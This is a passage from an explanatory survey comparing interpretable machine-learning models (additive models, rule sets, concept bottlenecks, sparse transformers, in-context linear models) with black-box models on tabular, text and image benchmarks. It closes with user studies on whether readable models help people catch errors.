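3. Ordinary trees, plain linear models and the rest came last.

The boosting machine's lead over symbolic regression was not statistically significant when the comparison used scores instead of ranks, so a single formula can sometimes do about as well as a set of curves. The boosting machine, symbolic regression and IGANN still performed best when the test data had a different range of outcomes from the training data, while trees and polynomial regression did worse.

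The methods had no such order in classification, where the boosting machine was slightly ahead, naive Bayes, a simple method that treats the features as independent, was clearly behind, and the others overlapped. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* also tests whether the properties of a dataset, such as its size or how linear it is, can predict which method will do better. They predicted this fairly well in regression but hardly at all in classification, so an analyst with a classification problem has to try several methods.

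GOSDT took about 100 times as long as an ordinary tree algorithm and was slightly less accurate, but its trees had far fewer nodes. Because of that difference in size, the result doesn't contradict the earlier finding that optimal trees beat greedy ones by a point or two. The extra time comes from the exact search rather than from sparsity itself. Linear regression with an L1 penalty, which also favors sparse models, was among the fastest methods and about as accurate as ordinary linear regression.

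None of the methods was a black box, so an analyst can use these results to choose among interpretable models but not to tell whether any of them is as accurate as a black box.

### Additive models against black boxes

In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven other common kinds, including black boxes, on 20 tabular datasets. They tuned both groups, which took 68,500 training runs, and concluded that there is no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability on such data. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* calls this strong evidence against the trade-off and reports that the boosting machine and IGANN were among the additive models that best combined accuracy with readability.

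"No strict trade-off" is a weaker claim than equal accuracy, though. It means that a readable model doesn't always have to be less accurate than a black box, but readable models can still be less accurate on average, as they are on TabArena.

Elo doesn't measure the size of the loss, because a model that loses narrowly on every dataset has the same record as one that loses badly. TabArena therefore also reports a measure called improvability. *Distance from the Best*, part of the manual for the model-ranking package evaluma, defines it as the average percentage by which a model must cut its error to match the best model on each dataset. For yes-or-no outcomes, the error is 1 minus the AUC. The table comes from a later version of the leaderboard in Purucker's files. Every model in it is tuned, and each entry averages versions of a model with different good settings.

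| Model | Elo | Improvability |
|---|---|---|
| RealTabPFN-2.5 (foundation model) | 1,622 | 5.0% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1,446 | 11.6% |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 1,429 | 11.1% |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 1,386 | 12.4% |
| Explainable boosting machine | 1,280 | 15.3% |
| Random forest | 1,179 | 17.9% |
| Linear model | 968 | 31.4% |

On these averages, the explainable boosting machine would have to cut its error by roughly 5% to match CatBoost and 11% to match RealTabPFN-2.5. On a problem where its AUC is 0.850, that means reaching about 0.858 and 0.867, respectively. Whether such differences matter depends on the decision the model is used for. These differences are much smaller than the gap between the boosting machine and a linear model. The boosting machine also outperforms the random forest, which Breiman gave an A+ for prediction.

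A few datasets account for much of the average gap. In the early version of the leaderboard, the boosting machine's mean improvability was 14.6% and its median was 8.6%. CatBoost's mean was 7.9% and its median was 4.6%. So on half the datasets, the boosting machine's error was within about 9% of the lowest error any model achieved.

The entry in the table averages several boosting machines, so it is also a little harder to read than a single one. As with the linear models, the average is still additive when the outcome is a number, but not exactly additive when the models average probabilities. The best single setting for the boosting machine had a rating of 1,241 and an improvability of 16.0%, so an analyst who wants one set of curves may lose slightly more accuracy.

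Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning*, which republishes the official ratings, lists the boosting machine at 1,272 points, LightGBM at 1,433 and the foundation model TabPFN-3 at 1,673 as of June 2026. With these ratings, the boosting machine should lose to LightGBM on about 72% of datasets and to TabPFN-3 on about 91%.

Boosted trees are therefore no longer the right black-box baseline. *Tabular Models Benchmark* (Kalelioğlu, October 2026) compared 13 models on 19 datasets, using a separate Elo scale. LimiX-2, the leading foundation model, scored 1,503, while LightGBM scored 673 and CatBoost 660. The benchmark is much smaller than TabArena and didn't include the explainable boosting machine. But if foundation models keep improving at this rate, parity with boosted trees will be weaker and weaker evidence of parity with the best black box.

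### A heart disease survey where every model ties

On some datasets, even the strongest foundation models gain almost nothing. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, trained ten models on a US health survey of 442,067 people. The models used answers to 37 other questions to identify the 5.7% who reported having had a heart attack. Before training, Bin Tareaf and colleagues decided to count the explainable boosting machine as no worse than another model if the results ruled out an AUC deficit larger than 0.005.

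| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| TabICL (foundation model) | 0.8440 |
| CatBoost | 0.8439 |
| Ordinary neural network | 0.8432 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.8430 |
| XGBoost | 0.8430 |
| Random forest | 0.8407 |
| Logistic regression | 0.8405 |
| TabPFN v2 (foundation model) | 0.8395 |

The boosting machine passed the test against all nine other models. TabPFN v2 came last partly because it could only process samples of 10,000 people at a time.

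However, all ten models score within 0.0045 of each other, which is less than the margin, and logistic regression is only 0.0035 behind the leader. The study is therefore strong evidence that this survey doesn't require a black box, but weak evidence for the boosting machine in particular, because these data contain little that a linear model can't capture. A dataset on which the models differed would be a harder test of the boosting machine.

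The choice of data affected accuracy far more than the choice of model. Many earlier studies of this survey reported an AUC of about 0.89. Bin Tareaf and colleagues reached the same figure with every model when they added an earlier diagnosis of angina or coronary heart disease and a chest scan as features. These often follow from a heart attack or its treatment, so they partly reveal whether a person has had one. Removing them lowered every model's AUC by about 0.05, roughly 11 times the difference between the best model and the worst. Adding artificial heart attack cases to balance the data, a common practice in this field, lowered the AUC from 0.843 to 0.809.

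Without retraining, each model's score fell by less than 0.002 on 430,755 new respondents from the following year's survey, and the boosting machine was still within 0.002 of the best model.

The main practical difference was speed. The boosting machine scored 88,413 people in 0.1 seconds, while TabICL took 1,153.8 seconds on a graphics processor. The boosting machine only looks up values in tables, while TabICL compares each new person with the training data. This advantage may not last. Codesota lists a prediction time of 0.58 seconds per 1,000 cases for TabPFN-3, compared with about 13 seconds for TabICL in the heart study.

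### Short rules against a neural network

Besides additive models, researchers have tested rule-based models against black boxes. In *TT-SPARSE*, Soegeng, Modi and Peyrin (2026) train a neural network that they can then rewrite as a set of rules. Each unit takes only a few yes/no inputs and outputs yes if their weighted sum exceeds a threshold. Training chooses both the inputs and the weights.

A unit with three inputs has eight possible input combinations, so a program can list its output for each one and turn the list into a rule. For example, if the inputs are "over 60", "high blood pressure" and "chest pain", and the unit outputs yes when at least two are true, the rule is "over 60 and high blood pressure, or over 60 and chest pain, or high blood pressure and chest pain". The final prediction is the sum of a weight for each rule that holds and a weight for each single feature. Representing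 an exclusive-or takes two units, one for each of the high-risk combinations.

The program shortens the rules further by ignoring combinations that never occur in the training data. For units with six inputs, this cuts the average rule from 19 conditions to seven. But when a new patient has one of these unseen combinations, the rule's output comes from the simplification rather than the network.

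Soegeng and colleagues compared TT-SPARSE with several other rule-based methods and with TabM, a strong neural network that, unlike the foundation models, is trained only on the dataset for each task. The table shows the AUC on all 14 yes-or-no tasks, ordered by TabM's score.

| Task | TabM | TT-SPARSE | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye movements | 0.680 | 0.631 | −0.049 |
| Blood donation | 0.719 | 0.755 | +0.036 |
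| Reoffending (COMPAS data) | 0.731 | 0.730 | −0.001 |
| German credit | 0.733 | 0.792 | +0.059 |
| Credit card default | 0.788 | 0.792 | +0.003 |
| Diabetes | 0.796 | 0.821 | +0.025 |
| Road safety | 0.885 | 0.776 | −0.109 |
| Income | 0.923 | 0.915 | −0.008 |
| Heart disease | 0.924 | 0.931 | +0.007 |
| Bank marketing | 0.935 | 0.910 | −0.026 |
| Electricity prices | 0.967 | 0.882 | −0.084 |
| Californian house prices | 0.967 | 0.931 | −0.036 |
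| Forest cover | 0.980 | 0.855 | −0.125 |
| Jungle chess | 0.997 | 0.892 | −0.105 |

TT-SPARSE is ahead on five tasks and behind on nine, four of them by more than 0.08. On COMPAS, a modern neural network trained on the defendants' own records does no better than rules with nine conditions in total, a comparison missing from the earlier contest.

On the datasets where TT-SPARSE loses a lot of accuracy, its rules are also hard to read. They contain 194 conditions for forest cover, 236 for road safety and 262 for jungle chess. Soegeng and colleagues cite a study that suggests people can't follow a rule set with more than about 50 conditions. Longer rules would recover some of the lost accuracy, but on the road safety data, another rule-based method needed 1,348 conditions to reach an AUC of 0.844.

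TT-SPARSE came closer to TabM on seven tasks with more than two classes, where it was never more than 0.013 behind. Rule-based methods fell further behind on some of the seven regression tasks. On a bicycle rental dataset, TabM had an R² of 0.955, and the best rule-based method, RuleFit, had 0.738, which makes RuleFit's typical error about 2.4 times as large. On the bicycle data in the section on additive models, the boosting machine with pairs had an error only 1.4 times as large as XGBoost's. The two studies used different black boxes and different test data, but this suggests that much of the loss comes from short rules and not from interpretability itself. Soegeng and colleagues didn't compare TT-SPARSE with the boosting machine. They work for a company that sells TT-SPARSE, so an independent test would be valuable.

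### Where the gaps open

Strong interactions are the best-supported cause of a gap, although the evidence comes from individual datasets. On the bicycle data, adding feature pairs nearly halved the boosting machine's error, so missing interactions must have caused much of the original gap. Jungle chess probably has the same problem, because the winner depends on where several pieces stand relative to each other. None of the benchmarks in this section relates the strength of interactions to the gap across many datasets, so they don't show how strong an interaction has to be before a black box is worth using.

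Low noise also seems to widen the gap, as the theory in the previous section suggests. On the six tasks where TabM's AUC is below 0.8, TT-SPARSE leads by 0.012 on average. On the other eight, it trails by an average of 0.061. But TabM's score is only a rough guide to how noisy a task is, and sorting by it exaggerates the pattern, since an unlucky result for TabM makes the task look noisier and TT-SPARSE look better. Dataset size could also explain the pattern, because the blood donation, German credit, diabetes and heart disease datasets have at most about 1,000 cases each, which is very little for training a neural network from scratch.

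Simple models used to have an advantage on small samples, but foundation models need fewer examples from a new table because they have already learned from many other tables. On the 36 smallest datasets in TabArena, Codesota reports that TabPFN-3 leads LightGBM by 253 points. Codesota doesn't list the explainable boosting machine for these datasets, so the gap between interpretable models and foundation models on small samples still has to be inferred.

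The evidence for datasets with many features is only indirect. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* finds that boosting machines, IGANN and trees do worse on regression datasets with many features, or with few cases for each feature, while linear models and symbolic regression are less affected. Black boxes may lose just as much accuracy under these conditions, in which case the gap wouldn't widen. When one feature is strongly correlated with the outcome, all the interpretable methods perform about equally well, which suggests that a complex model would add little.

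Predicting a number seems harder for additive models than predicting a class. In the early TabArena results, the tuned boosting machine had an average rank of 22.4 out of 45 entries on the 38 classification datasets, and 28.5 out of 44 on the 13 regression datasets. One likely reason is that AUC depends only on the order of the predictions. An additive model that underestimates every high-risk patient by the same amount can still rank them correctly, but in regression each of those errors would worsen its score.

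## Neural networks built from sparse or separate parts

The comparisons so far used tables with meaningful columns, such as age or blood pressure. In images and text, a single raw input means very little, so limiting how many inputs a model uses doesn't make it readable. Designers of interpretable neural networks must first build parts a person can name, then keep those parts few or separate.

### Why pixels and words make poor parts

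In *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*, Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026) point out that the columns of a table have no natural order, so swapping two of them loses no information. In images and text, much of the meaning lies in how neighbouring pixels or words relate, so swapping them does lose information.

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 raw inputs. A decision tree could use only three of them, with tests such as "pixel 31,877 is darker than 0.4". Anyone could follow the tree by hand, but its tests would not show what it had recognized. If the camera moved slightly, the same pixel would show something else.

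Additive models don't help either. Suppose every pixel is black or white, and each picture appears in the data as often as its negative. The negative of a chair picture still shows a chair, so every pixel is white in half of the chair pictures and half of the others. The best additive model then gives every picture the same prediction. Similarly, the sentences "The drug worked but the placebo did not" and "The placebo worked but the drug did not" contain the same words, so a scorecard with points for each word gives them the same total.

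Ordinary networks deal with this by combining raw inputs into learned features, layer by layer. These features are hard to interpret, partly because of superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, so one neuron helps represent several unrelated concepts.

### Concept bottlenecks

One solution is to choose the features in advance. A concept bottleneck model does this in two stages. A neural network takes, for example, a knee X-ray and estimates a list of named concepts, such as bone spurs or a narrowed joint. A simple model, often a linear one, then predicts the severity of the arthritis from those concepts alone. A doctor can read the second stage, correct a concept that the network got wrong, and see how the prediction changes. The first stage is still a black box, and training it usually requires people to label the concepts in thousands of images.

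How much accuracy the model loses depends on what the list of concepts leaves out. If 70% of the patients with a particular set of concept values have severe arthritis, no second stage can classify more than 70% of them correctly, even if the X-rays show which patients have it.

Training can get around this limit through leakage, where the concept estimates also carry information about something else. Suppose severity also depends on cartilage thickness, which isn't on the list. The network could estimate the probability of bone spurs as 0.91 when the cartilage is thick and 0.97 when it is thin. Both estimates indicate bone spurs, but the second stage can put a threshold at 0.94 and recover the thickness. This makes the model more accurate but its explanation false. It also means that a doctor who sees clear bone spurs and correctly changes 0.91 to 1 causes a wrong prediction, because the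 second stage now treats the thick cartilage as thin.

Leakage can occur only if the two stages adapt to each other. Designers can prevent this by training the network only to predict the concepts and the second stage only on the true concept labels. The model then loses the accuracy that leakage provided, and the remaining way to recover it is to use a better list of concepts.

### InterpretCC: experts on named groups of features

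InterpretCC avoids labelling concepts by having people sort the input features into named groups. Swamy, Montariol and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic User-Centric Interpretability Through Global Mixture of Experts*, used it to predict early in an online course whether a student would pass. They sorted 45 measures of student activity into groups such as effort, regularity and proactivity. Each group has its own small network, called an expert, and a gating network decides which experts to use for each student:

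$$\hat{y} = \sum_i G_i(x)\, f_i(x_{S_i})$$

Here $x_{S_i}$ contains only the features in group $i$, $f_i$ is that group's expert, and $G_i(x)$ is the weight the gating network gives that expert. Most weights are zero, so a teacher might learn that the prediction used only regularity and video watching. A simpler version, feature gating, selects individual features and passes them to one network.

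The table shows accuracy in per cent, adjusted for unequal class sizes in the course data.

| Task | Ordinary network | Feature gating | Group routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing an online course (average of four) | 76.2 | 80.8 | 79.2 |
| Breast cancer | 89.7 | 78.2 | 94.9 |
| News topic | 89.9 | 85.7 | 90.4 |
| Sentiment of short texts | 91.1 | 88.2 | 91.8 |
| Artificial data | 86.7 | 89.5 | 89.5 |

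Group routing appears not to reduce accuracy, but the comparison is tilted in its favor because its figures come from the best of several ways of grouping the features. Many of the differences are also within the margin of error. In a study with 56 teachers, participants found InterpretCC's explanations more useful and easier to act on than those of other interpretable networks.

The experts can be black boxes, so a teacher learns which groups of features mattered but not how. A more serious weakness is that the gating network takes every feature as input. Swamy and colleagues say that InterpretCC justifies telling a student that the model used no aspects of their behaviour outside the selected groups, but this is true only of the experts. Suppose that passing depends entirely on a quiz score. The gating network could send students with high scores to the effort expert, which always predicts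 a pass, and the rest to the regularity expert, which always predicts a fail. The predictions would be perfect, but the quiz score would never appear in the explanation. This case is extreme, but the design does not rule it out.

### XNNTab: a linear model on learned features

XNNTab lets the network learn its own features and names them afterwards. Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *XNNTAB*, built it for tabular data in four steps:

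1. Train an ordinary neural network. Call the outputs of its last hidden layer $z$.
2. Train a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites $z$ as a combination of features from a learned dictionary. The dictionary activations are $h = \max(0, Mz + b)$ and the reconstruction is $M^T h$. A penalty keeps most of the activations at or near zero.
3. Retrain the network's final linear layer, $W$, on the reconstruction.
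4. Multiply the two linear steps together. The score is $W(M^T h) = (WM^T)h$, a single linear model on the dictionary features.

To name a feature, a separate algorithm looks for a short rule describing the training cases that activate the feature most strongly. In the census data on income, one rule is "unmarried, aged 22 or under, and working at most 32 hours a week".

The table shows macro F1, which combines false alarms and missed cases into a score for each class and averages those scores over the classes. A perfect model scores 1.

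| Dataset | XNNTab | Same network without the dictionary | XGBoost | Better of logistic regression and a tree | Active features per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.795 | 0.796 | 0.815 | 0.787 | 29 |
| Bank customers leaving | 0.752 | 0.751 | 0.750 | 0.735 | 33 |
| German credit | 0.700 | 0.693 | 0.716 | 0.701 | 19 |
| Spam | 0.948 | 0.945 | 0.957 | 0.921 | 3 |
| Forest cover | 0.878 | 0.870 | 0.942 | 0.844 | 115 |
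| Gestures | 0.634 | 0.632 | 0.638 | 0.448 | 32 |
| Car ratings | 0.955 | 0.955 | 0.974 | 0.932 | 27 |

The dictionary barely lowers accuracy, since XNNTab never scores more than 0.001 below the network it came from. The ordinary network also trails XGBoost wherever XNNTab does, as on forest cover. Elhadri and colleagues didn't include an explainable boosting machine, which would have been a stronger interpretable baseline than a single tree.

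The last column shows that some predictions add up more features than anyone will read. A spam prediction uses about three, but a forest cover prediction uses 115. Many features are also near-duplicates. For example, three of the features used to predict income describe unmarried people with limited education, aged up to 37, 34 and 31.

The names are a bigger problem. The rule about young part-time workers covers only 1,516 of the 3,975 people who strongly activate its feature, yet the feature also affects the predictions for the other 2,459. For some features, the algorithm finds no rule at all. XNNTab's final sum is exact, but the meaning assigned to each term is a post hoc explanation.

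### Weight-sparse transformers

Language models are much larger, and their designers can't list the necessary concepts in advance. In the OpenAI study *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) instead limited the connections between a network's parts. Their models are transformers, the kind of network behind most language models. A transformer carries information about each token (a word or a piece of one) along a set of channels. Neurons and attention heads read from these channels and write back to them, and attention heads also move information between tokens. In an ordinary transformer, every neuron connects to every channel, often thousands of them. In the study's sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so a neuron has a handful of connections.

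After every update, the training algorithm uses a form of hard thresholding, which keeps the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. It starts with a dense network and gradually reduces the number of weights it keeps, usually over the first half of training. A weight set to zero can return if a later update makes it large enough.

Gao and colleagues trained the models on Python code and used 20 small tasks to measure how readable they were. One task is to close a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the circuit (a set of neurons and channels with the connections between them) that could do it with the fewest connections. The search freezes everything outside the circuit at its average value and stops when the circuit reaches a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer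 a probability of about 86%.

When sparse and dense models predicted code equally well overall, the circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller. The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another records whether it is single or double, and an attention head copies this information to the end of the text.

Gao and colleagues tested their understanding of a second circuit by using it to predict when the model would fail. To decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, the model averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text. They therefore expected a very long list to dilute the average and cause mistakes. It did, and very long lists also caused mistakes in dense models of similar ability.

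### The price of sparse weights

With a fixed total number of weights, setting more of them to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the network wider while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed makes the circuits smaller and the predictions better, because the same number of connections can go in more possible places. So there is a trade-off between ability and readability at any given size, but larger networks can have more of both.

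Sparse models, however, need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run. Part of the reason is that scattered non-zero weights can't make good use of the chip units that multiply solid blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100 chip, those units perform about 989 trillion operations a second, while the rest of the chip performs about 60 trillion. Gao and colleagues expect that sparse networks will never be as efficient as dense ones, and that nobody will be able to train an interpretable frontier model this way. They hope to reach the level of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, and use the results to study ordinary networks. In a later post, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, one of the team calls the need to train a new model a downside of the approach.

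A year later, the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) reported that it was still difficult to keep these models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and that training them still took far more computing power than training ordinary networks.

### Do the circuits describe the model?

Sparsity is built into the model, but a circuit comes from a separate search after training. The circuit is therefore a post hoc explanation, and a small one is useful only if its descriptive accuracy is high. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained small sparse models on simple stories and confirmed that they usually have smaller circuits than dense models, but also found several cases in which the search produced a circuit that the model didn't use.

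One test used a nonsense task: continue a phrase like "when leo went to the woods," with "is" if the name is male and "when" if it is female. The search still found a circuit of about 30 parts that did this with over 95% accuracy. The sensible version, continuing with "he" or "she", needed about 10 parts.

Another task was to choose the final pronoun in sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". In all the examples used for the search, the two names had different genders, so the answer could be found either by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. The full model was right 81% of the time even when both names had the same gender, so it must have been matching the first name. The search often returned a circuit that used the second name instead, which would have misled anyone relying on it to understand the model.

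Drori blames the search, not sparse training. Drori also switched parts off by setting them to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues replaced them with averages. Drori suspects that using averages would give more faithful but larger circuits. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits would not pass the strictest tests of faithfulness.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, examined single weights rather than circuits. They set one weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and asked a language model to write a short program describing those places. One weight, for example, matters at the words "import" and "from". A description counted as reliable only if it also worked on new text. Of the non-zero weights they sampled from OpenAI's sparse model, 15% had a reliable description. In Drori's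 models, the figure was 9.6% for a sparse model and 1.5% for a dense one with the same architecture. In Pythia-70m, an ordinary small language model, it was 0.4%.

Sparse training therefore makes a large difference, but most of the surviving weights remain unexplained. The true share of understandable weights may be higher, because the programs could test only for nearby words, not for meaning. But describing when a weight matters doesn't explain what it does.

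### Sparse activity and separate modules

Another option is to leave the weights dense but allow only a few neurons to be active at a time. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a five-layer language model on children's stories with 8,192 neurons in each layer, of which at most eight can be active for any token. To test whether a neuron had a clear meaning, they asked a language model to describe it from examples, then use the description to predict whether the neuron would be active in new ones. The predictions were correct 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for a dense model that predicted text equally well and 50% for guessing.

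The dense model needed only 1,024 neurons per layer, so readable neurons required a layer eight times as wide. This penalty is much smaller than the one for sparse weights, although the results come from a tiny model and very simple text. Special training may also be less necessary than it seems. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that the neurons of ordinary language models already give as sparse a description of the computation as sparse autoencoder features do.

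Modular training is meant to separate a network into parts that barely interact. Brain-inspired modular training gives every neuron a position in space and penalizes each connection by its strength multiplied by its length. This works like an L1 penalty that is larger for longer connections, so neurons that work together end up close to each other and apart from the rest. Seet and colleagues report that the method makes networks more modular and easier to interpret with only a slight loss of performance, but their results are limited to small tasks.

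However, separate parts aren't automatically interpretable. Many large language models are mixtures of experts, which use only a few of their sub-networks for each token. Korznikov and colleagues note that the active sub-networks still respond to unrelated concepts, because designers separated them to save computation and training didn't give each one a meaning.

### When a black box chooses the coefficients

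Two designs from 2026 are meant to make the predictions of tabular foundation models readable. In both, a large network produces a simple formula for each new case, and that formula gives the prediction.

*Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) presents TICL³, which uses a linear formula. TICL³ first fits a linear model to the predictions of TabICLv2, a newer version of the foundation model in the heart disease study. For each new patient, it then finds the 400 training patients whose TabICLv2 representations are most similar to the new patient's, and fits a second linear model to the first model's errors on them. The patient's score is the sum of the two models' outputs, and each feature's coefficient shows what it contributed.

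The table shows average accuracy in per cent. Every model had at most 1,600 training cases, which suits foundation models.

| Benchmark | Datasets | TabICLv2 | TICL³ | CatBoost | Explainable boosting machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-18 | 69 | 87.2 | 85.6 | 84.9 | 84.0 |
| TabArena-Lite | 38 | 88.0 | 87.7 | 86.6 | 86.5 |
| TALENT | 181 | 83.0 | 81.7 | 79.9 | 77.9 |
| BeyondArena | 98 | 83.9 | 83.3 | 82.4 | 82.5 |

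TICL³ is 1.1 points behind TabICLv2 on average and ahead of everything else in the table.

KernelICL, from Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, uses a weighted average of past outcomes:

$$\hat{y} = \sum_i w_i\, y_i$$

The weight $w_i$ is larger for training cases that the network represents as more similar to the new case. If the model gives equal weight to five past patients and four of them had diabetes, the predicted risk is 80%. On 55 datasets, the versions of KernelICL averaged 82.8% to 82.9%, compared with 82.9% for the same network with an ordinary final layer.

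But the weights are often too spread out to inspect. In the most accurate versions, they are about as spread out as equal weights on 29% of the training cases. Using only the five nearest cases makes each prediction easy to check but lowers accuracy to 81.3%.

Whether these models are inherently interpretable is debatable. In their favour, the formula shown is the one that makes the prediction, so the explanation can't differ from the model as it can with SHAP or LIME. It also seems unfair to object that a black box chose the coefficients, since people can read the tree GOSDT finds without understanding its search, and CALM uses XGBoost to choose its regions.

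GOSDT and XGBoost finish running before the first new patient arrives, and they produce a fixed model that anyone can read. TabICLv2 runs again for every patient, and the coefficients depend on that patient's features in ways that nobody can see. In the extreme, a black box could calculate a risk of 73% and output a linear model with a constant of 0.73 and no other terms, which would be exact but explain nothing. Something close to this happens in a faster variant of TICL³, where every coefficient is zero for 44% of the cases from real datasets.

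The standard version can mislead too. Suppose taking exactly one of two drugs, A and B, puts a patient at high risk, and the patient takes both. If the 400 most similar patients all take drug B, the local model gives it a coefficient of zero because its use doesn't vary among them. Yet stopping drug B would put the patient at high risk, and TICL³ would then compare the patient with different people and use different coefficients. Eisenberg and colleagues acknowledge that a zero coefficient doesn't mean the prediction is independent of the feature. CALM also switches between formulas, but it shows the reader the condition for switching.

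The objection is stronger than the defence. If an inherently interpretable model has to show how inputs become a prediction, only the last step of TICL³ and KernelICL qualifies. That step is still useful, because a doctor can check whether KernelICL's five nearest patients resemble the new one, however the network found them. But a doctor can't use either formula to work out what would happen if the patient's features changed, or to check the model before using it.

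On ten datasets, the linear model that TICL³ applies to every case was 76.1% accurate by itself. Adding the local corrections, which nobody can check in advance, raised accuracy to 89.9%. An explainable boosting machine would be better for a user who wants one fixed model that can be read as a whole. It trails TabICLv2 by 1.4 to 5.1 points on the four benchmarks.

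## The case for replacing a black box in high-stakes decisions

A readable model that trails the best black box by a point or two may still be the better choice when a wrong decision can cost someone their health or liberty. Rudin makes the best-known case for choosing it, which comes down to four premises:

1. For many high-stakes decisions, an interpretable model exists that is about as accurate as the best black box.
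2. People can use such a model to check decisions and correct them.
3. A black box with a post hoc explanation is a poorer substitute.
4. The extra work of building the interpretable model is worth its cost.

The accuracy comparisons support the first premise for some datasets but not others. Even where that premise holds, the conclusion also depends on the other three.

### Checking a prediction by reading the model

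Rudin's main reason for the second premise is that people often have information that the model lacks. COMPAS, for instance, doesn't account for how serious the current crime is, so judges have to allow for that themselves. Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. A judge who could read the formula would see that the current crime isn't in it.

A model may predict very well how often someone goes to the cinema, but anyone who hears that the person has just broken a leg should ignore its prediction. Researchers who study decision-making call this the broken-leg problem.

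Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether people handle such cases better when they can see how a model works. In four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. Some used a model with two features (floor area and number of bathrooms) and others used one with eight. Some could see the coefficients, while others saw only the predictions. Everyone saw all eight features of each apartment, and the models made the same predictions for nearly all of them, so differences in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

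Participants who could see the two-feature model were best at guessing its predictions. The average error of the guesses differed by up to $129,000 between groups, for apartments with an average price of $1.2 million. But these participants didn't follow the model more closely than people who saw only the eight-feature model's predictions. Following it more closely would have helped on ordinary apartments, where the model was more accurate than the people using it.

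To test whether people would notice a bad prediction, the researchers included a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom and predicted $1.5 million, which was far too high. Participants who saw the two-feature formula could see the cause of the mistake, yet their own estimates averaged $1.48 million, a smaller correction than that made by people who couldn't see inside the model.

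| Experiment | People | What was different | Noticing the overpriced apartment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Worse with a visible model |
| 2 | 750 | Prices divided by ten | Worse with a visible model |
| 3 | 1,000 | People made their own estimates before seeing the model | No difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half the people got a warning about unusual apartments | Worse with a visible model, but no difference with the warning |

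Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra detail on the screen distracted people from the apartment itself. The warning in the fourth experiment fits this explanation, because it drew attention back to the odd combination of rooms. A visible model didn't help people catch the mistake in any of the four experiments.

The participants were members of the public doing a short task for a small flat fee, and only a few of the apartments were unusual. A doctor who uses the same scorecard every day may do better. Participants in the experiments also reviewed only single predictions. An analyst can instead read the whole model before anyone uses it, which is how the pneumonia researchers found the asthma effect. The evidence for this kind of audit comes mostly from such cases rather than experiments, and experts can make mistakes too. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues cite a study in which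 data scientists over-trusted and misused both InterpretML's additive models and SHAP.

Research on explanations in general also gives reason for caution. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reports that explanations based on rules or examples often made people rely more on a prediction, even when it was wrong.

### Reading curves and heatmaps

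An additive model is harder to read than a formula with two coefficients. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* reports a user study in which 25 people answered two multiple-choice questions about how the hour of day affects bicycle rentals. Each person answered once using CALM's curves and once using a boosting machine's curve and heatmaps. The harder question was how long it takes for the hour to lower the prediction by 50 rentals, and 40% answered it correctly with CALM, compared with 12% with heatmaps. On the easier question, 68% were right with CALM and 56% with heatmaps.

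Over both questions, people gave 27 correct answers out of 50 with CALM and 17 with heatmaps. The gap was wider among the 13 people who rated themselves advanced or expert, who got 65% right with CALM and 31% with heatmaps, so inexperience alone doesn't explain the trouble with heatmaps. But the overall difference is only ten answers. The CALM questions also came first, after a warm-up on CALM's own kind of plot, while the heatmaps had no such warm-up. Even with CALM, people got nearly half of the answers wrong.

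Rosenberger, Schröppel and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Rashomon Effect*, studied whether different readers need different models. They trained 92 similarly accurate additive models of bicycle rentals. The models varied in which features they left out, how many heatmaps they had (one to three), how detailed the curves were, and whether some curves could only rise or only fall. An algorithm used 53 people's ratings to choose a model for each of them, while another 55 people got a model at random. Everyone then wrote five insights for the managers of an imaginary rental company.

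The 53 people ended up with 44 different models, but giving each person one of the 92 models at random would produce about 40, so the count is weak evidence for Rosenberger and colleagues' conclusion that people have distinct needs. The better evidence is that individual people rated some settings consistently and disagreed with each other about them. Getting a preferred model made no measurable difference to people's insights, which scored an average of 1.82 out of 6 with a chosen model and 1.88 with a random one. Most of the insights only described the plots, so the task may have been too easy to reveal a difference in understanding.

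### Whether counts predict understanding

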